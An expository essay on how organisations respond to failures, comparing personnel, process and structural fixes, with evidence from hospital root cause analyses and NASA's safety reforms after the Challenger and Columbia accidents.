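In *Learning through the Distribution of Failures within an Organization*, Vinit Desai (2015) studied whether the habit of blaming individuals affects later performance. He followed Californian hospitals that offered heart bypass surgery between 2003 and 2010. Desai predicted that a hospital would learn less when its failures came mainly from one unit or person, because its leaders would see an individual problem and not look for other causes.

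CU Denver Business School's *Study by Associate Professor of Management Vinit Desai Published in Foremost Management* (2015) reports results from over 115 hospitals that supported Desai's argument. Death rates improved most where the deaths were spread across many surgeons' patients. Where a few surgeons accounted for the deaths, more surgeons tended to leave. Hospitals tended to make additional changes to procedures only when the deaths were more widely spread. The school's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

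Desai measured where the deaths occurred and used psychological theory to infer how hospital leaders interpreted them. Researchers would have to interview the leaders to confirm this inference. He also compared personnel fixes with process fixes, so his results provide little evidence about changes in authority, although he recommends looking for structural solutions too. Larsen, in *The Failure Trap*, a digest for managers, claims that deaths increased when hospitals fired the surgeons they blamed. The business school is more cautious, allowing that turnover may have been enough in some cases.

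Deaths can also cluster by chance. Suppose five equally good surgeons each operate on 100 patients a year, and every patient has a 3 per cent risk of dying. Each surgeon should expect three deaths a year, but in about one year out of three at least one of them will have six or more. If the hospital dismisses that surgeon, the replacement will probably have fewer deaths, and the dismissal will appear to have worked. The dismissed surgeon may not have made a mistake. Westaby, De Silva and Petrou (2015), in *Surgeon-specific mortality data disguise wider failings in delivery of safe surgical services*, reviewed patients' records and found that surgical error did not cause most deaths around the time of an operation.

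However, some individuals do stop improving. *Giving up learning from failures?* reports that heart surgeons learned from their own failures only up to a point, then stopped. The study covered more than 300 surgeons in 133 hospitals, according to Carnegie Mellon University. A hospital would therefore also be making a mistake if it never considered personnel fixes.

The statistical methods used across this field also call for caution. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* simulated data in which nobody learned anything, and the standard method still showed strong learning from failure. When the paper applied improved methods to real data on liver transplants, it found no direct evidence of such learning. Desai compared hospitals with one another, so an error that affected all of them equally would not explain his result, but one that depended on how deaths clustered might.

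### Restructuring for show

Organisations also make the opposite mistake of restructuring when structure did not cause the failure, or of announcing a new structure that changes nothing. They do this, John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977, because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have certain offices and committees, and setting them up brings legitimacy whether or not they improve its work. Staff then carry on much as before, and Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal structure from daily work decoupling. The hospitals that adopted matrix structures because these were fashionable fit this description.

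After an accident, a company might appoint a chief safety officer because regulators, insurers and journalists expect one, but give the officer no power to delay a product. The managers may sincerely believe in the new role but never decide what happens when the officer disagrees with the sales department.

An outsider can look for decisions that have gone differently since the change, such as a launch that a new officer delayed. Finding none is a reason to suspect that the change had no effect, but it isn't proof, because engineers who expect a strict check may fix problems beforehand.

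### When restructuring does harm

Real restructuring has risks too. Mellert and colleagues studied them using a global reinsurance company's records of large losses from 1978 to 2008. They excluded losses from weather and transport, took the 500 largest that remained, and dropped extreme values and cases with too little information. This left 414 losses in 54 countries, each between 55 million and two billion Swiss francs.

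One person used press coverage and investigation reports to code the cause of each loss as either the organisation and its employees or technical and external factors, such as defective equipment or vandalism. The same person then looked for any organisational change in the two years before the loss.

| Change in the previous two years | Before 253 losses caused by the organisation | Before 161 technical or external losses |
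|---|---|---|
| Any change | 61% | 28% |
| Merger, acquisition or new ownership | 30% | 9% |
| Layoffs, outsourcing or downsizing | 23% | 10% |
| Restructuring | 34% | 16% |
| Reporting lines and management structure | 2% | 0% |
| Other, including new top leaders | 38% | 14% |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one for reporting lines. The sample included only six changes of reporting line, too few to show whether such changes are safe or dangerous. All six came before losses that the organisation had caused, but that would happen about one time in twenty even if changes of reporting line had no connection with the cause of a loss.

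The comparison also includes only companies that suffered a large loss, so it cannot show how often a reorganisation leads to one. A company may reorganise because it is already in difficulty and then suffer the loss anyway. The coding may also have exaggerated the link. The coder counted a loss as technical when nobody could determine its source, and records that sparse might easily omit a reorganisation too.

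In the figures reported by Mellert and colleagues, losses were most strongly associated with the "other" category of changes, which includes new top leaders. This does not support their conclusion that structural changes had a stronger link with losses than other changes did, and it suggests that replacing the person in charge may be no safer than restructuring. Restructuring also often coincided with layoffs, so it is hard to tell whether the harm came from the new structure or the loss of staff. Giving a safety engineer the power to stop a production line is a much smaller disturbance than most of what the study counted as restructuring.

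Published research gives a more favourable picture of organisational change. Mellert and colleagues cite a 1992 review of 63 studies in which outcomes for the organisation improved about 48 per cent of the time, stayed the same about 46 per cent and worsened about 5 per cent. They suspect that few researchers look for harm and few companies publicise it. They also cite estimates that around 70 per cent of change efforts fail. The two figures are compatible if most of the failures left the organisation no better or worse off. In that case, an unnecessary reorganisation usually just wastes effort, with a small risk of something much worse.

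### Three questions to ask after an incident

Three questions from separate lines of work can help managers avoid both mistakes. They are aids to judgement, and there is no agreed way to score the answers.

Suppose an operator at a biscuit factory loads the wrong reel of wrapping film when the production line switches from plain biscuits to peanut ones. The peanut biscuits are packed in plain-biscuit wrappers, and a customer has a severe allergic reaction. The factory could retrain or dismiss the operator, change the procedure for switching products, or change who controls the line.

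The psychologist James Reason popularised the substitution test, a way of judging whether an individual deserves blame by asking whether a competent replacement would have failed in the same place. The test can reveal that a manager is more at fault than the employee. An article in Harvard Business Review gives the example of an employee who loses concentration near the end of an overlong shift that the manager assigned.

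The factory's managers describe the situation to three other operators without mentioning the accident. All three say the reels look alike, and according to the records, each has loaded the wrong reel in the past year and caught it in time. Retraining or replacing one operator would therefore achieve little, though it would have been the sensible place to start if the others had never made the mistake.

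Asking colleagues whether they would have made the same mistake works badly when they know the outcome, because the mistake then looks more obvious than it was. They may also share a bad habit, in which case everyone needs training. If a replacement would have failed too, managers still have to decide whether to change procedures or structure.

When the same failure recurs after a process fix, managers have a reason to look further from the symptom, because a repair close to it has already failed. This follows from Cyert and March's account of search.

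The factory had a similar mix-up 14 months earlier and introduced a checklist for the operator to sign before restarting the line. The operator signed it this time too. When the managers asked how people used the checklist, they learned that operators usually signed it after the restart, because the production manager's bonus depended on how many hours the line ran. The procedure was sound, but the bonus discouraged people from following it, which points to a structural change.

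The managers should not reject all process fixes. A scanner that prevents the line from starting until the reel matches the product is also a process fix, and it would work however impatient the production manager was. It is also risky to conclude that a repair worked because no failure has followed it. If a failure happens once in five years on average, there is a 55 per cent chance of three years without one even if the repair did nothing.

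If someone knew of the danger but lacked the authority to act, more training will not help them, and a new form may only give them another way to report a problem and be ignored. In the well-known case of the space shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003, NASA's rigid hierarchy made it hard for engineers to raise a concern unless they were certain of it, according to Psych Safety's *Strategies for Learning from Failure*.

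A quality technician at the factory had written twice to the production manager about mixed-up reels and had asked for a pause at every change of product. Only the production manager could stop the line. The factory should probably let the technician stop it, and have the technician report to someone whose pay does not depend on output.

After almost any accident, somebody will remember having been worried, so the managers should check when the technician gave the warnings and how many others came to nothing. If the technician had raised 50 alarms that year and two were justified, a power to stop the line could have meant 48 needless stoppages. Preventing an allergic reaction may justify that many, but the managers should know the number before they grant the power. The technician might also be afraid to use it. Dahlin and colleagues cite research in which nurses and orderlies were less willing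 to discuss errors with doctors when there was more distance between the professions. A technician with that fear would need support from senior managers more than a new job description.

Given these answers, the factory has reason both to buy the scanner and to change the technician's authority. The scanner deals with wrong reels, and the technician can respond to dangers that no scanner checks for. If the technician had noticed nothing and the operators had been signing the checklist at the right time, the scanner alone would probably have been enough.

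## Hospitals: what is recommended after patients are harmed

Hospitals have a formal procedure, root cause analysis, for deciding what to change after a failure. A team traces an incident to its causes and recommends corrective actions. Researchers have collected and ranked thousands of these recommendations, which gives an unusually full record of the changes that organisations choose. Most of the recommendations are for training or changes to written policies, and hardly any would clearly move authority from one person or group to another.

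### From an incident to a recommendation

Root cause analysis began in engineering as a way to find hidden faults in production processes, and health services adopted it in the 1990s. According to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US healthcare organisations, has required it after serious incidents since 1995. *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis* describes it as a toolbox of methods. A small team from several professions tries to establish what happened, how and why. Its members might ask "why?" five times, or draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces the incident back through the events that could have led to it.

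In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) studied the reports of such teams in Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals. In one recurring type of incident, staff gave a patient a drug that the patient was known to be allergic to. The electronic prescribing system should have warned them, but the team found that somebody had typed the allergy into a free-text box, which the software could not compare with a prescription.

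Teams that investigated incidents of this type recommended different changes, even after finding the cause. Some wanted staff to get more training or to check allergy histories more strictly. Others wanted the hospital authority to convert the free-text entries into a form that the software could check.

Researchers know little about how teams take the last step, from causes to recommendations. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, reviewed 11 studies that covered 2,818 incidents in 171 hospitals. None of the studies reported that investigators used a particular method for this step. Only one mentioned inviting staff and patients' families to suggest recommendations.

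### Strong, medium and weak actions

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, ranks corrective actions as strong, medium or weak. Actions rank higher when they depend less on people remembering and complying. Researchers in other countries have adapted this hierarchy. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) gives an Australian example of each rank.

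Their weak action was to share the lessons of an incident with the relevant department. This helps only if staff hear the lessons, remember them and act on them. Their medium action was to review a programme of "safety huddles", short team meetings about risks, to make sure they had a clear structure. A better structure makes staff more likely to raise a risk, but somebody still has to notice it first.

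The strong action was a change to the electronic record. Doctors can adjust the criteria for calling emergency help to a patient, and the investigators wanted the record to require authorisation for any adjustment from a registrar (a doctor in specialist training) or someone more senior. This would prevent a junior doctor who forgot the rule from adjusting the criteria without authorisation.

The Joint Commission's *Development of Strong Corrective Actions* (2016) recommends finding at least one stronger or intermediate action for every root cause. The commission accepts that training and policy changes are often necessary, but considers them unlikely to be enough on their own.

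The ranking does not match the division into personnel, process and structure. Lea and colleagues used the Veterans Affairs hierarchy to sort 4,579 recommendations. Some of their categories are listed below, each with the kind of repair it involves.

| Recommendation | Rank | Kind of repair | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weak | Personnel | 1,257 |
| New procedure, memorandum or policy | Weak | Process | 676 |
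| Improvement to an existing policy | Medium | Process | 306 |
| More staff or less work for each | Medium | Mostly personnel | 17 |
| Simulation training with refreshers | Medium | Personnel | 13 |
| New clinical team | Medium | Structural if it changes who does or decides what | 5 |
| Standard equipment or processes | Strong | Process | 66 |
| Forcing function | Strong | Usually process | 16 |

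A forcing function is a design that makes the wrong action impossible, such as a connector that does not fit the wrong tube. It is strong because it does not rely on people remembering what to do. But it does not change anyone's authority, so it is a process fix.

A new safety committee, by contrast, may be a structural change but a weak action. It could take a decision away from a head of department, but its members would still have to attend, notice problems and insist on a remedy. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) used a similar hierarchy from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. They classed measures that formalised roles and responsibilities as weak, along with training.

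The Australian lock on the emergency criteria is structural because it takes a decision away from junior doctors, and strong because software enforces it. A written rule would take away the same decision but would be easy to ignore on a busy night. An organisation that changes who may decide something can therefore make the change more reliable by building it into the equipment.

### What investigators recommend

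Bowditch and colleagues randomly sampled 300 investigations from 2022 and 2023, 100 from each of three Australian states. All concerned incidents in the most serious category of harm. The reports contained 1,006 recommendations. Some recommendations combined several actions of different strengths, so the researchers assigned 1,314 labels in all. The Australian percentages below are shares of those labels.

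Kwok and colleagues ranked 760 recommendations from 214 reports written between 2016 and 2018. Lea and colleagues' figures cover the 3,262 recommendations that fitted the hierarchy. Their review includes the Hong Kong study, so the last two columns overlap.

| | Australia | Hong Kong | Review of 11 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6% | 2% | 7% |
| Medium | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Weak | 43% | 82% | 65% |

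Strong actions are rare in all three. Only 61 of the 300 Australian investigations proposed even one, and 42 made no recommendation at all.

The difference between Australia and Hong Kong is less impressive than it looks, because it depends partly on how the hierarchy ranks policy changes. Training accounted for 61 per cent of the Hong Kong recommendations but only 16 per cent of the Australian labels, where the most common action was to review or improve an existing policy. The hierarchy ranks that action as medium but writing a new policy as weak. If the 250 Australian labels for reviewing policies were also ranked as weak, the medium share would fall from 51 to 32 per cent and the weak share would rise from 43 to 62 per cent.

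Structural changes are harder to count, because the hierarchy has no category for moving authority. The closest categories in the review by Lea and colleagues are new clinical teams (five recommendations), changes to a team's make-up (two) and new staff roles (one), which together account for eight of the 4,579 recommendations. Other structural changes may be among the 500 recommendations to change a process or routine, or among the 656 that were too vague to classify. One Brazilian hospital made 280 of the vague recommendations, which amounted to "provide counseling".

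English hospitals showed a similar preference when the National Health Service (NHS) asked them what they had done, or planned to do, after reviewing patients' deaths. *NHS ‘Learning from Deaths’ reports* covers the programme's first year in 222 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals and other services. The most common action was a review of a process, procedure or care pathway, which 128 trusts reported. Thirty trusts reported no action.

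Investigators tend to find what they look for, which explains part of the pattern. In almost every Australian report, the investigators claimed to take a systems approach, which means looking for causes in the whole organisation and its surroundings. Yet 47 per cent of the contributing factors they identified concerned the people involved, compared with 19 per cent for the organisation. In 32 investigations, all the factors concerned people.

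But the causes that investigators identify only partly explain why their recommendations are weak. In Hong Kong, investigators attributed 49 per cent of root causes to the system and 46 per cent to staff behaviour, yet 82 per cent of their recommendations were weak. Part of this mismatch arises because Kwok and colleagues counted gaps in education and training as system causes. Without those gaps, system causes make up about a third of the total, still far more than the share of recommendations that were strong or medium.

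The Hong Kong teams also attributed 30 per cent of root causes to staff violating a policy. A violation is normally deliberate, but Kwok and colleagues found that many of these staff had forgotten a step or had not understood the situation. The investigators often stopped there. If they had asked why the step was easy to forget, they might have recommended something other than another reminder.

### Whether strong actions prevent more harm

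The ranks reflect how well people expect an action to work. The expectation is reasonable, since a lock still works at the end of a long shift, when staff may forget things, but it needs testing against what happened to patients afterwards. Kwok and colleagues did not measure outcomes. Hong Kong's hospital authority checked hospitals' progress with their recommendations every six months but did not evaluate the results.

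Lea and colleagues found no study in their review that fully reported whether incidents recurred, and noted the same gap in the wider literature. One study mentioned that similar incidents had happened again despite several investigations. In another, from US intensive care units, local managers rated 277 completed actions, judging that 84 per cent had made things better or much better and none had made things worse. The managers may have been generous about changes in their own hospitals, and their ratings do not show whether strong actions worked better than weak ones.

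Staff in other surveys are less satisfied. In *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a study of health workers in Australia and elsewhere, the vast majority disagreed that hospitals reliably carried out recommendations or that the recommendations led to real improvements. By contrast, Charles, Hood and colleagues (2016) write in *How to perform a root cause analysis* that thorough analyses have reduced surgical errors in many specialties. Even if they are right, a successful analysis may have led to actions of several ranks at once, so its success would not show which rank reduced the errors.

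Outcomes are hard to measure because serious incidents are rare in any one hospital. Hong Kong's hospitals reported 29 cases in two years in which staff had left an instrument or other material inside a patient, or about one case per hospital every three years. A few years without another case at one hospital therefore prove little, and researchers would have to pool data from many hospitals to see an effect. They would also need better records, because reporting systems detect only a minority of incidents, and a hospital whose staff start reporting more of them will appear to be getting worse.

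Strong actions also tend to be harder to carry out. Suppose new equipment would prevent 60 per cent of one type of incident but has only a 30 per cent chance of reaching the wards, while a checklist would prevent 25 per cent and has a 90 per cent chance of adoption. On average, the equipment would prevent 18 per cent of these incidents and the checklist 22.5 per cent, so the weaker action is the better choice unless the hospital can do both.

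Liberati and colleagues doubted that hospitals should have borrowed such hierarchies from industry. They examined 42 safety measures planned by clinical teams in four NHS hospitals. The teams were looking for hazards before anyone was harmed, so they had no incident to explain and nobody to blame. Even so, 35 of the measures were what the institute calls administrative controls, which its hierarchy ranks among the weakest. Six were engineering controls, and only one, replacing pumps used to prevent blood clots, ranked higher. Hospital staff may be poor at designing safety measures, but Liberati and colleagues thought the ranking might be wrong for hospitals.

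They object first that the hierarchy ranks an action by its label. Training can mean a lecture or a realistic simulation in which a whole team practises an emergency, and some successful safety programmes have relied on training. The Veterans Affairs hierarchy partly meets this objection by ranking simulation training with refresher sessions as medium. But hospitals usually recommend other kinds of training. Lea and colleagues counted 13 recommendations for simulation training with refresher sessions and 1,257 for other training.

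A second objection is that the hierarchy ignores whether an action suits the hazard. Liberati and colleagues cite Fred Manuele, who suggested using the hierarchy within a wider decision-making method. If staff don't know a procedure, teaching them may work better than any new device. Contingency theorists made the same argument against universal principles of management. On this view, whether training is weak depends on the hazard, just as whether a centralised structure is bad depends on the organisation's circumstances.

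Defenders of the hierarchy can accept this and still criticise what hospitals do. Kwok and colleagues found recommendations that ranked low in the hierarchy and did not fit the hazard either. After a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic, one team blamed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The team did not explain what had been unclear, and recommended telling staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

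The objection is stronger in mental health care, where the hazard is often what a patient may decide to do. Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, agree that engineering controls are better suited to stable hazards and standard routines. They add that such controls are still possible in psychiatry, such as alarms on the tops of doors from which patients might hang themselves.

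Liberati and colleagues argue that the hierarchy ranks actions only by their content, although an action's success also depends on whether managers support it and respected clinicians accept it. The Joint Commission's guidance partly addresses this by requiring hospitals to measure, for every action, either whether it was carried out or whether it worked. A hospital that followed this guidance would eventually learn which of its actions were as effective as their rank implied.

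Some researchers propose using the hierarchy only to prompt ideas. In a brainstorming method that Liberati and colleagues describe, each level becomes a question, so a team has to consider whether it could remove a hazard before it settles for a warning. People who used the method came up with more options and more varied ones. This seems the safest use of the hierarchy until researchers know more about its effects.

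### England's change of policy

National rules can also push investigators towards weak actions. From 2010 to 2023, the Serious Incident Framework required NHS trusts in England to investigate incidents that met set criteria, mostly about how badly the patient had suffered. Trusts normally had to finish within 60 working days. The bodies that paid for care reviewed each report and closed the case when they were satisfied.

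For *Closing investigations*, Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues (2025) interviewed 49 staff in six trusts about this policy. Its stated aim was learning, but the staff described struggling to meet deadlines. Inspectors asked about overdue investigations, and managers followed progress on charts that showed completed work in green. One member of a patient safety team recalled the attitude as "it needs to be green as opposed to anything else". Under that pressure, a training session has an advantage over a new division of responsibilities, because a manager can arrange it and record it as complete within weeks.

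Investigating the cases that met the harm criteria took time that investigators might have spent on larger changes. One trust reported 44 serious cases of pressure ulcers (skin injuries from lying or sitting too long) in a year and had to write a report on each, often listing the same five or six causes. Many investigators did this work on top of a full-time job. Each report also gave busy departments more actions to carry out.

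The policy's replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, gives trusts more freedom to decide which incidents to investigate and how. It also moves them away from root cause analysis towards systems-based methods, which examine how people, tasks, equipment and the organisation affect one another. If poor methods and too many investigations were making recommendations weak, the new framework should have led to stronger ones.

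Challinor and colleagues tested this in a mental health trust that serves about 1.4 million people. The trust completed 28 comprehensive investigations in the year from January 2022, under the old policy, and seven in the year from January 2024, under the new one. The researchers compared these seven with seven chosen at random from the earlier 28.

The later reports scored better on several measures. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for involving the people affected rose from 0.86 to 2, and the average for recommendations that addressed the system and rested on evidence rose from 1 to 1.86. However, NHS England's scoring tool describes what a good systems-based report should contain, so reports written by that method were likely to score higher.

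The solutions themselves ranked no higher in the hierarchy in the later reports. Administrative controls made up 47 of the 57 solutions in the earlier reports (82 per cent) and 121 of the 136 in the later ones (89 per cent). In both sets, the most common solution was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard.

This does not show that the new method made recommendations weaker. If four more of the earlier solutions had been administrative, the two shares would have been almost equal. Even if every solution were independent, the margin of error for the change would run from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 18. The true uncertainty is greater because solutions in the same report come from the same investigators and the same incident, and there were only seven reports in each group.

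The incidents also differed. All seven later investigations concerned deaths, two of them homicides and five that Challinor and colleagues call non-accidental. The earlier seven concerned four deaths, a medication error, a case of aggression and a patient whose physical health had deteriorated. A physical safeguard is probably easier to design against a medication error than against a homicide by a patient living at home, so the different incidents alone could have raised the administrative share.

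The later reports proposed about 19 solutions each, up from eight. Together they contained 15 solutions above the administrative level, compared with ten before, so the number of stronger solutions rose although their share fell. Any benefit to patients depends on how many of the 136 solutions the trust carried out, which the study did not measure. The trust had only recently adopted the new method, and its investigators may improve with practice. The method seems to have made the reports more thorough without changing, at least at first, the kind of solution they recommended.

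### Training and independence of investigators

Better training for investigators might help. Hong Kong's hospital authority last organised its own course in root cause analysis in 2009, and Kwok and colleagues found that most team members had received no formal training since then. But training is a personnel fix, and it will help only if investigators make weak recommendations because they don't know of better ones.

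de Feiter, Visser and colleagues (2025), in *Improved quality of recommendations after sentinel event analysis*, tested a three-hour workshop at a patient safety conference in Saudi Arabia. The 36 participants worked in small groups on a case in which a patient had not properly resumed treatment with blood-thinning drugs. They wrote recommendations, learned a method for judging them, and then revised their lists. The method first asks whether a recommendation is clear, states the intended improvement, and explains how it would prevent a similar event or reduce the damage. A recommendation that passes is then graded by its likely effect.

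Three of the eight groups dropped out after the training. In the other five, 22 of 36 recommendations (61 per cent) passed the first test before the training, and 19 of 23 (83 per cent) passed afterwards. The share rose because the groups deleted recommendations, and none added a new one. The number that passed fell from 22 to 19, although a shorter list may be easier to carry out. Only four recommendations moved into a stronger category.

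The statistical evidence is also weaker than reported. De Feiter and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005, but a standard chi-squared test on their published counts gives about 0.08, which does not normally count as significant. The judges were two trainers in the method, and nobody measured whether the recommendations would have made patients safer. So the workshop may have taught people to recognise a badly written recommendation, but there is little sign that it taught them to think of a stronger one.

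Investigators may also know of a stronger action but lack the authority to make it happen. All of Hong Kong's public hospitals use the same electronic record system. If a team found a fault in it, the proposed correction had to pass through consultations, several committees and technical tests, which usually took months or years. Meanwhile, colleagues might question the team's competence, or resent a large change that they blamed on one person's mistake. A team could avoid all this by recommending training in its own department.

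This would explain why teams that found the same fault in the allergy records recommended different fixes. Converting the records required a decision far above the department, while reminding staff to check did not. Training investigators to recognise strong actions would not remove this obstacle. Kwok and colleagues suggest analysing similar incidents together, since senior managers would find a pattern across several hospitals harder to dismiss than one team's report.

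Bowditch and colleagues recommend independent investigative bodies with permanent staff, and cite the national bodies in England and Norway as examples. An investigator who works for the hospital may hesitate to criticise its managers or to propose something they cannot afford. Under England's old policy, investigators were supposed to have had no part in the patient's care, but most worked for the trust they were investigating. The policy reserved fully independent investigations for cases where people might challenge the trust's objectivity.

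The evidence that independence leads to stronger recommendations is indirect. Bowditch and colleagues note that specialists in human factors (the study of how people interact with equipment and their working environment) often identify 15 or 16 contributing factors when they analyse aviation incidents, compared with an average of about three in the Australian hospital reports. But this comparison is mainly about expertise, since a hospital could employ such specialists without making them independent.

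Investigators who keep their distance from the hospital can also miss information. Some staff interviewed by Mesinioti and colleagues thought that investigators, because they were expected to be objective, had excluded people who were involved in the incident and knew how the work was really done. An outside body may be better placed to recommend a change to a record system shared by 43 hospitals, but unless it can also order the change, the managers who run the system still decide whether to make it.

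## NASA: independent engineering authority after Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven astronauts aboard. Both times, investigators concluded that the people who checked for danger depended too much on the people who had to launch on time. After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters but gave it no authority over the safety staff at the field centres, where most of the work took place. After Columbia, NASA took the power to waive technical requirements away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

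### What failed in each accident

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two accidents in *Report Volume I* (2003). Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because hot gas burned past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the rocket motor, had recommended a delay because the forecast was colder than for any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged them in a teleconference. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, took a vote without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation.

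The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually known as the Rogers Commission, found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. It also found that the safety staff had missed a clear trend. The O-rings in this type of joint had given trouble on one of the first nine shuttle flights and on more than half of the next sixteen. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

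During Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing, and the shuttle broke up when it re-entered the atmosphere. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers assessing the damage wanted photographs of the wing. Managers asked them to show a "mandatory need" for the photographs, which they could hardly do without seeing the damage. Safety staff attended the meetings but, according to the board, only listened and agreed.

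### What NASA changed after Challenger

After Challenger, NASA used all three kinds of repair. It appointed new directors at the Johnson, Marshall and Kennedy centres, which ran the shuttle. It redesigned the booster joint, which kept the shuttle on the ground for 32 months, and changed its pre-launch reviews. A new procedure also sorted unexpected events into "in-family" ones, which resembled earlier events, and "out-of-family" ones, which got more attention. NASA came to treat foam strikes as in-family, so a procedure meant to highlight serious problems led it to pay less attention to the one that destroyed Columbia.

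The structural changes were incomplete. The Rogers Commission had asked for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA, enough staff to do it, and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA set up the office in July 1986, but the Columbia board found that it had set policy and given advice without directing the safety staff. Each centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and still relied on the programmes for money.

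This seems to only partly resemble the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, because the new office did some real work. It quickly began studies of in-flight problems, overtime and the shortage of spare parts. But NASA had followed a similar course after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Congress required separate safety offices then, and their funding stayed tied to the programmes they oversaw.

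Pressure on the safety staff then increased. In the decade before the loss of Columbia, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power. From 1996 a single contractor took over much of the shuttle's operation, including many safety duties, and NASA cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half.

Several reviewers had criticised this structure before Columbia's last flight. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. A team that NASA chartered in 1999 also found too little independence. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety group should hold one of three "keys" to a launch, so that it could stop any flight. However, NASA's outside safety panel concluded in 1996 that the new contract had not created unacceptable risks.

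### Why the board judged the safety staff dependent

The board's first objection was to how safety staff were funded. A programme bought safety services from a centre, so the programme's budget determined how much checking it received. The experts who did the checking relied on the programme for their livelihoods, so a safety engineer who raised too many problems would be criticising a customer.

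One official at Johnson had so many roles that he was checking his own work. He headed the centre's safety division for the shuttle, served as the shuttle programme's own safety manager, and represented the headquarters safety office at critical points. He also ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch. The board objected that no one could independently assess their own work. It did not accuse him of doing any of these jobs badly.

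The headquarters office signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, and in principle it could refuse. But the safety staff had little ability to carry out detailed analysis of their own, so it was hard for them to judge when to refuse. They had to accept the programme's analysis or argue against it in a meeting where the other side almost always knew more.

The programme also controlled exceptions to the rules, called waivers. NASA kept a list of components and what would happen if each failed. It had 4,222 entries for failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these, about three in four, had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a component, so a waiver was not necessarily a sign of carelessness. But more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review, and the programme that granted them also benefited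 from them.

### What the board recommended

The board chose to change the structure that controlled the shuttle's technology, after considering two other courses. It thought that improving NASA's policies and procedures would help but had "critical limitations", and it rejected grounding the shuttle for good because it did not want to end human spaceflight. It also held that retirements, resignations and transfers would not solve the problem, though it insisted that individuals remained accountable.

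The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main recommendation was a separate Technical Engineering Authority, which would write the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also look for trends, take charge of hazard reports, decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. It would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

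The power to decide what counts as an anomaly could have mattered in October 2002, when a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. NASA had classed earlier losses of foam from the same part of the tank as in-flight anomalies. Programme managers gave this one a lower status and postponed the deadline for correcting the problem until after the next flight, then until after Columbia's. Engineers with no schedule to protect might have insisted on a fix before the next flight, but they might also have shared the common belief that foam was harmless.

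A second recommendation was to give the headquarters safety office direct line authority over all shuttle safety staff. Those at the centres would then take orders from the office that had previously only advised them. The engineering authority would be a separate group responsible for the requirements, and the safety staff would check that the programme met them.

The board wanted both groups to have funding that the programme did not control. Programme managers could then no longer save money by buying fewer safety reviews. Independent funding can still be inadequate, because headquarters can also make cuts, as NASA's leaders did in the 1990s under pressure from the White House and Congress.

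Lastly, the board wanted NASA to reorganise the office that was supposed to combine information from every part of the shuttle. That office did not cover the orbiter, which carries the crew, and the orbiter's managers usually sent nobody to the office's meetings. Lawrence and Lorsch would have called this a failure of integration, and a separate engineering authority would be one more group to integrate.

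The board described the attributes of a safer organisation but left the design to others, according to its executive summary, which Spaceflight Now published. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that NASA had to carry out 15 of the 29 recommendations before the shuttle could fly again. Most of these concerned the physical cause of the accident, such as the loss of foam.

### The organisations that served as models

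The board based its design partly on two US Navy programmes. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor years without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE, which began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, certifies that submarines can resist flooding and recover from it. In both programmes, the programme manager manages cost and schedule while someone else is responsible for the technical requirements.

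A third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch. The Air Force's expendable rockets had a failure rate of 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones.

These impressive records are weak evidence that separating authority makes organisations safer. Air Force and commercial rockets may have differed in design, maturity and budget as well as in who checked them. The board also picked organisations that had succeeded, as some early contingency theorists did, and did not look for ones that had separated authority and failed. Naval Reactors has other strengths too. Its director serves for at least eight years, it documents the reason for every technical requirement, and its leaders ask for minority opinions.

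### The Independent Technical Authority and its redesign

NASA first responded to the board by setting up the Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer. A list of appointments in SpaceNews shows that it was led by Walter Cantrell, an admiral who had briefed the board on SUBSAFE. In May 2005, Government Executive's *Risky Business* described the chief engineer's role in approving shuttle launches as managerially and fiscally independent.

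The authority was a network of experts rather than a department. The chief engineer issued each expert a warrant, either for a system, such as the orbiter or the propulsion system, or for a discipline across the whole agency. Warrant holders set technical requirements and approved exceptions to them. They did not report to programme managers, and they charged their time to an agency-wide pool. On matters of human safety they had the same standing as a programme manager, and headquarters settled any disagreement. The programme manager stayed in charge of everything else.

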